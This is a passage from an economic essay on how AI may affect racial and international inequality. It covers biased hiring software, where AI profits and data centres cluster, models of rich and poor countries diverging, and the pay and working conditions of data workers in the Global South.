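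None of the six main findings in the Stanford study concerns race. If the people missing out on work are mostly young graduates seeking office jobs, the early losses could fall more heavily on white and Asian workers than on Black and Latino ones. That would narrow the racial gap for a while, mainly by making some white workers worse off. The Federal Reserve's survey found that Black families' incomes fell between 2022 and 2025, but nobody has shown that AI was responsible. A 2010 study by Kenneth Couch and Robert Fairlie found that Black men were among the first to lose their jobs in earlier downturns, but so far AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has increased firing.

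Since hiring is where the change is happening, racial bias in the software that screens applicants could matter a great deal. Tests have produced conflicting results, even about which race the software favours. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names, and the models preferred white-associated names in 85% of tests and Black-associated names in 9%. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues found that models scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men but scored women higher. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that leading models favoured Black applicants when prompts included realistic details about the employer. These results may not hold for the newer models released since. Human recruiters discriminate too. When Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious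 applications to large American companies, applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about two percentage points less often. But an applicant rejected by one biased manager can try another company, which helps much less if both companies use the same software.

### Where AI work and profits cluster

The people who build AI live in very few places. In 2021 Mark Muro and Sifan Liu of the Brookings Institution estimated that the San Francisco and San Jose areas had about a quarter of American AI companies, patents and conference papers, and that 15 metropolitan areas had about two-thirds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. In Britain, a 2023 government study found that about three-quarters of AI companies had their registered offices in London and the two regions next to it.

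Evidence is mounting that AI is helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead, according to The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026). McKinsey expects investment to concentrate in fields such as AI software, chips, robotics and biotechnology. Gioino reports McKinsey's estimate that white workers are 30 to 50% more likely than Black or Latino workers to have jobs in those fields.

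Profits spread more widely than jobs because shareholders live all over the country, but most of the profits go to places where people already own a lot of assets. A software engineer in San Francisco may receive a high salary and shares in her employer, while a warehouse worker in Mississippi whose company buys a robot gets neither.

Some losses will fall on rich cities, because the regions with the most AI jobs also have many workers exposed to AI. These cities can usually absorb losses better than other places. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university, the study by Manning and Aguirre found higher concentrations of highly exposed workers with few options in smaller metropolitan areas, college towns, the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest. These areas often have fewer alternative employers. Rural workers also spend 34% of their hours on physical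 tasks, compared with 28% for urban workers, so they would be more vulnerable if robots improved quickly.

### Data centres in rural and southern areas

Rural areas do receive some AI investment. About 67% of planned American data centres are in rural communities, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. A data centre brings construction work, a large taxable property and sometimes new power lines. Residents have to weigh these benefits against land and water use, strain on the electricity grid and the cost of public services, as Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026) describes.

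Places that host data centres get few permanent jobs from them. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which argues for tighter control of the industry, cites an electricity company's finding that data centres create about a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. It adds that states give up almost $2 million in tax revenue on average in exchange for these jobs. The specialists who build the centres often travel from project to project.

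Tax revenue can make hosting data centres worthwhile. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters, data centres provide more than a third of the county's general revenue. But Loudoun was already among the richest counties in the country and could negotiate from a strong position. Poorer places often compete for data centres by offering to waive the taxes that would have helped them.

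In the South, many of the places with data centre projects have large Black populations. The news organisation Capital B reports that residents there complain of higher electricity bills and less drinking water while technology companies collect hundreds of millions of dollars in tax breaks. It quotes the campaign group MediaJustice, which accuses the industry of choosing towns that lack the power to resist, but it also describes residents delaying projects through local laws and environmental complaints. Even when a town gets good terms for hosting a data centre, the profits go to shareholders elsewhere.

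### How long places take to recover

The closest recent comparison is the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, which grew rapidly from the 1990s and levelled off around 2010. The economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and two colleagues estimated that this competition eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. The losses were concentrated in certain towns, such as those that made furniture or clothing.

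Economists had expected workers to move to other places or industries within a few years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that the hardest-hit areas still had fewer adults in work and lower incomes per person in 2019, almost a decade after the shock had stopped growing. Their later work with two other co-authors found that total employment in these places had recovered by 2019, but mostly because new people, many of whom had been children when the factories closed, took jobs in services such as health care, shops and restaurants, often at low pay. Few of the original factory workers shared in the recovery. People also became less likely to move into or out of these areas, unlike the Black families who left the cotton South.

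Lisa Kahn, Lindsay Oldenski and Geunyong Park found that Hispanic workers lost more factory jobs than white workers because more of them worked in the affected industries. The gap between Black and white workers narrowed, partly because Black workers were less exposed. As with AI, the effect on each group depended on where its members worked.

If McKinsey's estimate that 11 million people will change occupation in ten years is right, AI would disrupt about five times as many workers as Chinese imports did. Many of them would be office workers in large cities, where they would have more employers to turn to than workers in a furniture town. That advantage would shrink if AI affected many kinds of employer at once, and full automation would remove it. The generation that rebuilt employment in the factory towns took service jobs that machines could not yet do.

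### Experiments on who gains from AI at work

Some evidence suggests that AI can help less skilled workers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that when a company gave its customer support staff an AI assistant, the number of problems they solved per hour rose by about 14% on average and by about a third for newer and less skilled staff. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) collected ten studies of this kind. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which covered investment analysis, running a business and debating.

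Benzell and Myers explain how the same technology could first narrow a gap between workers and then widen it. Suppose a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at each. A strong worker has a skill of 4 at the first task and 9 at the second, and a weak worker has 1 and 4. AI can do only the first task, and each worker uses it once it is better at that task than they are.

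| Quality of AI at the first task | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the weak worker benefits, and the gap halves. Once AI is better than both workers, the strong worker's advantage in the second task matters more each time AI improves, and the difference in output grows again. The ratio stays at 1.5 in this example, but it would also rise if the two tasks were harder to substitute for each other. An experiment with one year's models is therefore a weak guide to the effects of the next year's.

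These experiments also measure only how much AI helps people who already have the job. An employer whose beginners become a third more productive may hire fewer of them. Customer support is one of the occupations where AI helped new staff most, and the Stanford data show young people's employment falling there. Call centres could have more equal pay among their staff while hiring fewer young people of any race.

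### Cheap AI for small firms

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a speech at Yale in November 2026 that small firms could gain from AI in a way that large ones would not, because they can rarely afford lawyers, programmers or marketing staff. If competition between AI companies makes the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet became, it could give small businesses skills and information they now lack (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Barr said that competition had kept access fairly broad so far, and that some firms could meet most of their needs with smaller models (IANS, *US*, 2026). He saw relatively little displacement of workers and significant evidence of higher productivity. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), he raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit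 most.

Barr also described the opposite outcome, in which a few companies dominate, smaller firms struggle to get comparable technology and income flows to the owners. He did not predict which would happen, but urged society to prepare, while adoption is still at an early stage, for the possibility of serious short-term disruption.

Even the better outcome might not narrow racial gaps. Cheap AI helps every small firm, and Black households own very little of the value of private firms. The racial gap in business ownership would shrink only if Black entrepreneurs gained more than others, which is plausible if a lack of expertise is holding them back. If their main obstacles are finding money and customers, cheap AI would help them less, and might even hurt them, since established firms with more of both could use it to expand.

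## Why poorer countries might stop catching up

People in a declining region can move to a richer part of their country, and national taxes usually pay for some support for those who stay. People in poor countries get much less help from either migration or taxes, because rich countries restrict immigration and share little of their tax revenue. Poor countries have narrowed the gap mainly by growing faster than rich ones, and several economists think AI could end this faster growth.

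### How catch-up growth works

Rich countries grow mostly by inventing better products and methods. Poor countries, where many people do work that produces little, can grow by importing existing machines and methods and moving workers into jobs that use them. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 workers farm, producing $1,000 each a year, and 20 work in factories with imported machines, producing $5,000 each. Total output is $180,000. If two farmers move to the factories, output rises by $8,000, or 4.4%, without any new invention.

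Saving also adds proportionally more to a small stock of capital, as it did for Black Americans after 1870. Suppose a rich country's capital is worth four years of its output and it saves a fifth of its income. Its saving adds 5% to its capital before depreciation. With the same technology and a capital share of 30%, a country with a tenth as much capital per worker would have capital worth 0.8 years of its output, so saving a fifth of its income would add 25%. In practice, poor countries grow far more slowly than that because they lag in technology, schooling and government.

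*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes manufacturing for export as the one development model that has been enormously successful over the past fifty years. Advisers once told South Korea to specialise in rice, which it was then relatively good at growing. Its government chose industry instead, starting with simple goods that needed cheap labour and moving on to complex ones. Exporting brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and practical knowledge.

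Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Kremer, Willis and You present evidence that general catch-up began much later, around 2000. If Kremer, Willis and You are right, AI would interrupt catch-up that most poor countries began only recently.

### When machines replace cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that automation could worsen the terms of trade of countries that rely on selling cheap labour, meaning that the price of their exports would fall relative to the price of their imports. In their model, a poor country owns no capital and exports simple labour-intensive goods to countries that own capital. World output per worker is k^α and the wage is (1 − α)k^α, where k is the world's capital per worker and α is the capital share. Automation raises α. The table shows the effect of raising α from 0.3 to 0.4,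 where k is measured in units such that automating is worthwhile whenever k is above 1.

| Capital per worker | World output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 → 1.32 (+7%) | 0.86 → 0.79 (−8%) |
| 10 | 2.00 → 2.51 (+26%) | 1.40 → 1.51 (+8%) |

In the first row, the world gets richer and the poor country gets poorer, absolutely as well as relatively. In the second row, capital is so plentiful that the growth in output outweighs labour's smaller share. A country that owns some capital gets part of the gain. Starting from the first row, a small increase in automation hurts only countries with less than about 43% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China's economy has changed enough for it to be among the countries that gain.

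Workers' losses may be temporary. Higher returns on capital encourage people to build more of it, which pushes wages back up. In a model with only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off in the long run. If land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may collect the gain, and workers could lose permanently.

Automation can also lead companies to close factories in poorer countries. Companies moved production abroad to save on wages, so they have less reason to keep it there once machines do the work. Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that poor countries can no longer rely on labour-intensive exports alone, and suggest using AI to raise productivity in farming and services. They add that catching up in knowledge may be harder than before, since private companies hold much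 of the expertise and data behind AI.

Trammell and Patel make the stronger claim that under full automation, output depends only on capital, so a poor country no longer gets more output from each machine than a rich one. In the example above, saving a fifth of income would add 5% to capital in both countries. Income per person would then stay roughly proportional to each country's starting capital. A country with $10,000 of capital per person would remain 20 times poorer than one with $200,000.

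This conclusion holds only if both countries save at the same rate. If the poorer country saved 40% of its income and the richer one 20%, it would catch up in about 64 years, or sooner if returns on capital were as high as Trammell and Patel expect. But a country at $10,000 per person, like a poorer household, would find it very hard to save twice the share of its income that a rich one does. Faster population growth would also spread its capital more thinly.

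### How better robots widen the gap

In an IMF model, rich and poor regions diverge even without full automation. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) compares two regions that differ only in productivity, meaning how much they produce from the same inputs. This gap makes income per person 15 times higher in the advanced region, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Firms use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any technology that closely replaces labour, including AI software. Robots initially account for 4% of income in the advanced region, and their productivity then doubles in both regions.

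High wages give firms a reason to replace people, so the advanced region uses more robots from the start:

robots per worker (advanced ÷ developing) = (wage ratio)^σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. If wages are ten times higher in the advanced region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, a hundred times as many when σ is 2 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. An improvement in robots helps most where firms already use a lot of them. With σ at 3, output in the advanced region eventually rises by about 39% and output in the developing region by much less. With σ at 1, both gain equally.

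The size of σ is therefore the main question. In data on 43 countries in 2010, a country with 1% higher wages had about 1.65% more industrial robots per factory worker. Alonso and colleagues take this and similar evidence to suggest a value between 1.5 and 3. Richer countries may also have more robots because they make more cars and electronics, which would exaggerate the effect of wages. Poorer countries are adopting robots too, and middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.

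Capital flows can also make the developing region worse off in absolute terms. Investors move money to the advanced region, where robots earn more, and with σ at 3, output and wages in the developing region fall for a time. People there who invested abroad later receive income from the advanced region's robots, so the developing region eventually consumes more than it produces. Blocking these flows would prevent most of the temporary fall but also give up almost all the long-run gain in consumption.

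The other effect works through prices. In a version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers, robots replace only the unskilled, who make up 98% of the developing region's workforce and 70% of the advanced region's. The goods that unskilled workers make become cheaper, and the developing region's output can fall permanently. But Alonso and colleagues note that the price effect reverses if machines replace skilled workers instead. Today's AI does office work much better than manual work, so for now prices may be moving in poor countries' favour, though capable, cheap robots would change that.

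In the model, a single improvement in robots widens the gap between rich and poor countries to a new level, where it stops growing. The gap need not be permanent, because a poor country could still close it by becoming more productive. It would also gain more from doing so than before, since higher productivity would attract robots too. The model takes the reasons for low productivity as given, so it cannot show whether AI would make them easier or harder to overcome.

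### Why GDP can mislead

GDP measures what a country produces, while national income measures what its residents receive. They are related by

national income = GDP × (1 − capital share × foreign-owned share of capital),

if residents own nothing abroad. Suppose a country's GDP is 100, its capital share is 30% and foreigners own half its capital. Foreign companies then build automated factories there. GDP triples, the capital share rises to 90% and foreigners own 80% of the capital.

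| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 300 |
| Income of workers | 70 | 30 |
| Income of local owners | 15 | 54 |
| Income of foreign owners | 15 | 216 |
| National income | 85 | 84 |

Measured by GDP, the country has caught up a great deal, but its people together receive slightly less income than before. Workers have lost more than half their income, while local owners have more than tripled theirs. If foreigners had still owned only half the capital, national income would have nearly doubled, to 165.

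This is an extreme case, but the gap between GDP and national income already matters. Multinational companies book so much profit in Ireland that its statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income, which in recent years has been less than 60% of GDP. Ireland taxes those profits and has become rich, so foreign ownership does not rule out large gains for residents. A government that attracts companies by promising not to tax them keeps much less of their profits.

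### Paying for foreign AI

A country can also lose income by buying AI services from abroad. Suppose a Brazilian accounting firm pays local staff $100 for a job and then switches to a foreign AI agent for $80. The firm saves $20 and the staff lose $100. If they find no other paid work, Brazil's income falls by $80, even though the firm now gets more done per hour of paid work. If they find other work that pays at least $80, Brazil loses nothing.

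*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this trade-off. Exporters have an advantage over local services because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. With Brazilian figures, wider use of agents in local services lowers the country's real output if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, however little the agents cost to run. The threshold is about 66% in industries that trade abroad.

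Paying for the agents can require a lot of extra exports. If agents took over a quarter of tasks in both kinds of industry, by the model's formula, output of tradable goods and services would have to rise by about 31% in Brazil and 16% in Mexico to keep national income the same. People could still consume more with a lower income, because local services would be cheaper. Over time, local workers may lose the skills that agents replace, which would let the agents' suppliers raise prices unless they face competition.

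These figures come from 2014 national accounts and assumed rates of adoption, not from observed use of agents. The losses also depend on displaced workers staying out of work. With full employment, agents that cut costs raise real output in the model, though wages may fall.

Countries that sell office services abroad face a more direct threat, because foreign clients can use AI agents instead. India and the Philippines have large call-centre industries, and Kenya has many online freelancers who write, transcribe and program. There is little direct evidence of the effects so far. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which studies Kenyan freelancers, notes a lack of research on how AI affects particular freelance tasks, especially in developing regions.

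### Who uses AI and where the chips are

AI has reached poor countries quickly, but people there use it much less than people in rich countries do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) measured use of Anthropic's Claude by dividing each country's share of conversations by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means average use.

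| Country | Score, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

Working-age Singaporeans used Claude about 23 times as much per person as working-age Nigerians. India's total use was second only to that of the United States, at 7.2% of the world's conversations. Anthropic reports that India was still second in November 2025, but its share had fallen to 5.8%. These figures cover only Claude, which is not available in China and may be more popular with programmers than other chatbots are. Over half of Indian use in August was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

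In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) again found that GDP per person explained much of the difference in use. *The Financial Times* took this as a warning that AI could deepen inequality, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the research does not support that conclusion. The critique is partly right. People in rich countries use more of almost everything, so heavier use does not by itself show that AI is widening the gap. Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity allowed for this, but these indexes do not. Among more than 70 countries that use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, and OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) finds that income alone does not explain the difference.

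AI chips are more geographically concentrated than AI users. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a fraction of all AI chips. The same year, researchers at Oxford found that only about 30 countries hosted cloud data centres with specialised AI chips, and almost none of those countries were in Africa or South America.

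A programmer in Nairobi can use chips in Virginia, so a country does not need its own data centres to benefit from AI. But it has to pay the owners of the chips and the model for the service. If AI takes over a large part of the economy, a country without chips would be buying much of its labour from abroad.

### What the IMF and UNDP expect

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI's effect on countries' growth based on how much of the economy AI could affect, how prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. In this IMF model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access in poorer countries would shrink the difference but probably not remove it.

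UNDP expects a divergence for similar reasons. It describes a capability gap, because rich countries can put AI to use sooner in companies, hospitals and government offices. It also describes a vulnerability gap, because poorer countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines may lose jobs and lack the money to retrain workers. A lack of skills is a large obstacle. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city residents and fewer than one in five rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions.

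A country's mix of industries also affects how much it gains from AI. UNDP puts productivity gains at 3 to 5% in finance and below 1% in agriculture, so a country that relies on farming gains less than one that relies on finance, even if both adopt AI at the same speed.

These forecasts cover the difference in growth between rich and poor countries over the next decade or so. They assume that people keep working and that poor countries keep benefiting from AI, though less than rich ones do. That would slow or reverse catch-up growth for a time without making the income gap permanent.

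### Exposure in 141 countries

Poor countries also have fewer jobs that current AI could affect. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined estimates of how exposed each occupation is with employment figures for 141 countries. A country's score is the average exposure of its workers:

exposure = Σ (workers in occupation j × exposure of occupation j) ÷ total workers.

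The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large financial industry. Most of the differences come from office work, which employs 61% of workers in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers farm. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with figures for both, largely because more of them work in offices and sales.

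Less exposure means fewer jobs at risk but also less to gain. A country that scores 0.10 higher on exposure has on average about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. The measure covers software but not robots, assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, and leaves out China because detailed data were missing.

Some countries are exposed to AI job losses abroad as well as at home, because many of their people work in other countries and send money back. Money sent home from Russia is worth 37% of GDP in Tajikistan, so job losses in Russia would reduce the incomes of Tajik families. Money sent home by migrants, mostly from the United States, is worth about 25% of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador. When Murugan and colleagues include this income, their estimates of exposure rise substantially for all four countries.

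### The case for continued catch-up

The first argument against a new divergence is that most users of generative AI seem to live in developing countries. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries and 14% in developing countries used it in late 2025. Developing countries have more than four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so these figures imply that they have about three-quarters of users. No earlier technology reached poor countries in such numbers so soon. The poorest countries still have few users, however. World Bank researchers found in 2024 that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to ChatGPT.

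AI could also make expert help cheap where experts are scarce. UNDP's examples include tutoring, translation, disease screening without specialists, and phone apps that identify crop pests. Early trials are encouraging. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school students who used a chatbot after school for six weeks, with teachers' guidance, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who did not, a large effect for so short a programme. In a study of nearly 40,000 clinic visits in Nairobi, run by OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

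Nearly free medical advice from AI is worth more to a family that could never afford a doctor than to one that already has a good doctor. If a lack of knowledge is what holds poor countries back, as Comin suggests, AI could remove that obstacle. But advice is useful only to people who can act on it. In an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling.

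Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend using AI to reduce the cost of learning and adopting technology in weaker economies, instead of only widening access. They worry most about countries that fall below a minimum level of skills. In their view, the effect of AI depends on whether it mainly helps already skilled people or makes skills easier to acquire.

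Low exposure may also give poor countries time. If AI replaces office workers before manual ones, it will disrupt rich countries first, and poorer countries can see which responses work. Software will probably be better and cheaper by the time they adopt it, and open-weight models may prevent a few foreign companies from setting the price. But a delay helps only if governments use it to build skills or acquire assets, and robots that can do manual work could arrive before then.

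Capital could move to poor countries as well. Companies now avoid places without enough skilled workers, even where wages are low. Trammell and Patel write that once machines can run themselves, robot factories "can easily go anywhere", even to places with few people or little schooling. This is consistent with their prediction about relative incomes, which depends on who owns the capital rather than where it is. In the GDP example, the income from the factories left the country. A country would still gain if it taxed the factories, owned part of them or charged for the land and energy they used.

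Cheap tutoring, easier adoption of technology and a delay in job losses make people's work more valuable or keep it valuable for longer. They are good reasons to expect catch-up growth to continue while AI remains a tool or automates only part of the economy. If AI automated the whole economy, they would still improve people's lives, especially their health, but would no longer narrow the income gap, because nobody would need the extra skills.

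### Natural resources and the Gulf states

American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because energy is plentiful there. Trammell and Patel see this as a partial exception to their argument that catch-up growth will end. The exception is small because natural resources earn about 5% of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their share of world income would probably not exceed 5% for a long time.

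A 5% share of world income would transform the poorest countries, though it is very little for developing countries as a whole. Low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people and less than 1% of its income, so 5% would raise their income per person to more than half the world average. But nobody is proposing to give them that share, and foreigners own much of what they have. Trammell and Patel report that foreigners own about half of the natural resources in South Africa, which is not among the poorest countries.

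Resource prices could also go either way. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to help companies use less energy and fewer materials, which would hurt countries that export them. They thought these savings would probably exceed the electricity used by data centres. That looks less certain given a forecast, cited by UNDP, that data centres' electricity use will nearly triple by 2030. In the much longer run, Trammell and Patel expect most of world income to go to owners of natural resources, once robot factories and solar panels cover the planet and land becomes the main limit on growth.

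The Gulf states are a poor guide to what other countries can do. They are already rich, have small populations and have spent decades turning oil revenue into ownership of companies abroad, including AI companies. Nigeria also exports oil, but at $70 a barrel its output of about 1.5 million barrels a day is worth less than $200 a year per person, before production costs. The same calculation for the United Arab Emirates gives about $7,000 per person.

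## Accounts that treat racial hierarchy as a system of power

The IMF's two-region model assumes that one region is less productive but doesn't explain why, and Comin and Mestieri measure how intensively countries use technology but don't explain the differences. Several scholars of race and colonialism think the explanation is power. In their view, hierarchies last because laws, markets and companies keep reproducing them, and unequal ownership is only one of the results.

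### A system built by slavery and colonialism

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò gives the broadest of these accounts in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022). He argues that the Atlantic slave trade and European colonialism built a worldwide system, which he calls the Global Racial Empire, that still directs advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. He compares it to a network of aqueducts built from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries. Water follows the same channels until somebody rebuilds them, so people can gain from the system today without having done anything wrong.

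Táíwò (2022), in *The Constructive View of Reparations and Philosophical Frameworks of Global Justice*, uses his own job as an example. In 1838 the Jesuits who ran Georgetown University, where he teaches, sold 272 enslaved people to save it from insolvency. He points out that the sale is part of the reason that the university exists and that he gets paid.

The economists need one model for households and another for countries, but Táíwò applies a single account to both. He describes the same uneven accumulation between white and Black workers and between the Global North and the Global South (roughly, the world's richer and poorer countries). Mises Wire, a libertarian site, quotes the passage to attack it.

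Most of his evidence is historical. The main statistical part, produced with Anna Saez and Chun Hin Tsoi, concerns climate change. They found that the states most vulnerable to it are former colonies and the least vulnerable are former colonisers. This fits his account but does not show that a system is still at work, because it would also be true if colonialism had simply left a wealth gap that has been slow to close.

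According to African Business' *What form should slavery and colonialism reparations take?* (2025), Táíwò expects recent gains in racial justice to reverse unless people make a "deliberate political effort" to prevent it. He does not call the hierarchy permanent.

### How Adams thinks value flows

In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, applies a similar argument to AI. Poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour. Companies in richer countries turn these into AI systems, sell them worldwide and keep most of the profit. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025) explains that this kind of empire needs no conquered territory because control comes from owning computing power, training data and algorithms.

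Dependence continues after a country adopts AI. Adams (2024), in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*, says developers in poorer countries must do at least twice the work to adapt AI to local needs because companies build it largely on English-language data. She also expects outsourced work to return to rich countries as machines become cheaper than people. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz include the same danger in their model.

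Her evidence for where the gains will go includes a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that China, North America and Europe would get 84% of the $15.7 trillion AI would add to the world economy by 2030, while Africa, Oceania and the less developed parts of Asia would get only 8%. That forecast predates ChatGPT by five years. Investment figures are firmer. Kraus reports in *AI risks making global inequality worse* that more than 80% of private AI investment in 2024 was in the G7 countries and 0.05% was in Africa. But investors also go where they find customers, engineers and reliable electricity, so the figures don't show how much of this imbalance comes from colonial history.

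Adams also notes that South Africa's Gini coefficient has risen since its government set up a commission on AI and related technologies in 2018. This is weak evidence, because AI can't have affected many South African incomes in the years that followed.

There is better evidence that AI work follows colonial routes. Hammer and Park (2021) argue in *The Ghost in the Algorithm* that digital industries in general do. Madagascar was a French colony until 1960, and according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), its data companies still work mainly for French clients. A shared language would be enough to explain this, though French is spoken in Madagascar because France colonised it.

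### Why Tacheva and Ramasubramanian reject reform

Tacheva and Ramasubramanian trace what they call AI Empire to racial capitalism, white supremacy, colonialism and a social order that favours heterosexual men. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian describe five mechanisms through which it works:

- *Extractivism* is taking data, labour and minerals for profit.
- *Automation* hands decisions about people to software that reflects its makers' biases.
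- *Essentialism* reduces people to a few measurable categories.
- *Surveillance* tracks them, and marginalised groups most of all.
- *Containment* shuts out or confines people whom those in power regard as surplus.

They conclude that making AI fairer one problem at a time would leave these mechanisms in place. Of these, containment is the most relevant to full automation. The economists' models predict that people whose work nobody needs will have low incomes, but do not cover how governments and owners will treat them. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian expect confinement and exclusion, and cite China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

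Their paper is a framework supported by examples. They include surveillance in China and caste discrimination in India in the same system as white supremacy in the United States, and they do not specify what evidence would count against the framework. Their main example of resistance is a May 2023 vote in Nairobi, in which more than 150 African workers who had moderated content or trained AI for Western and Chinese companies chose to form a union. This example fits poorly with their rejection of reform, because unions usually bargain for better terms within an industry.

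### What data workers earn

Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and remove violent posts. Their work is the clearest evidence that AI depends on poorly paid people in poorer countries. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian cite a report that contractors paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to help train ChatGPT.

Low pay in a poor country may reflect only a lack of better jobs. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, attributes the concentration of data work in the Global South to limited job markets, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. In Madagascar, data workers earn about as much as others in the local outsourcing industry. Social Europe notes that many digital workers in Africa are not badly paid by local standards, though they receive a tiny fraction of the profits.

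Pay differences within a single platform are harder to explain this way. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports average earnings of $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia and $1.33 in Africa on the same international platforms, using figures published in 2018. Part of the gap exists because clients reserve some of the best-paid tasks for people in certain countries, most often in North America. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) cites research on the freelance site Upwork, which found that foreign contractors got fewer jobs than domestic ones and lower pay for the same type of work.

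However, pay does not follow a simple colour line. Annotators for *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments, earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya, under pay scales that the researchers' institution set for each country. Yet average income is somewhat higher in India than in Kenya. Data workers in rich countries do not always do well either. CWA, an American trade union, found that US data workers' experience contradicts the common belief that they have thriving, well-paid careers.

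Working conditions are stronger evidence of unequal power than pay. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform, suddenly cut off many Kenyan workers. According to AFP (2025), Kenya's Data Labelers Association says Remotasks owed them money, while the platform's parent company says it had paid for all completed work and closed accounts for breaking its rules. A former moderator in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) that her employer repeatedly left her "on the bench" for months without a stable income. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan data labeller, says in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments in the Global South give away educated labour without fighting for workers' rights.

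Some employers have improved. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers, lists changes made by Sama, one of the contractors that trained ChatGPT. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its contractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. But WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that there is little solid data on what these workers earn, so nobody can say how common such improvements are.

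Data workers' low pay is a different problem from the one Trammell and Patel worry about. Companies pay these workers little but still need them, so the workers can organise and strike. If AI learned to do their labelling work, they would lose that leverage along with their wages.

### Would the gap return after a transfer?

Suppose a government transferred enough wealth in a single year to make the average wealth of two racial groups equal. The gap would stay closed, apart from chance variation, if unequal ownership were its only cause, but it would reopen if institutions still made one group's wealth grow more slowly. The table shows the ratio between the groups' average wealth after the transfer.

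| Remaining disadvantage in yearly growth | At the transfer | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 points | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 points | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

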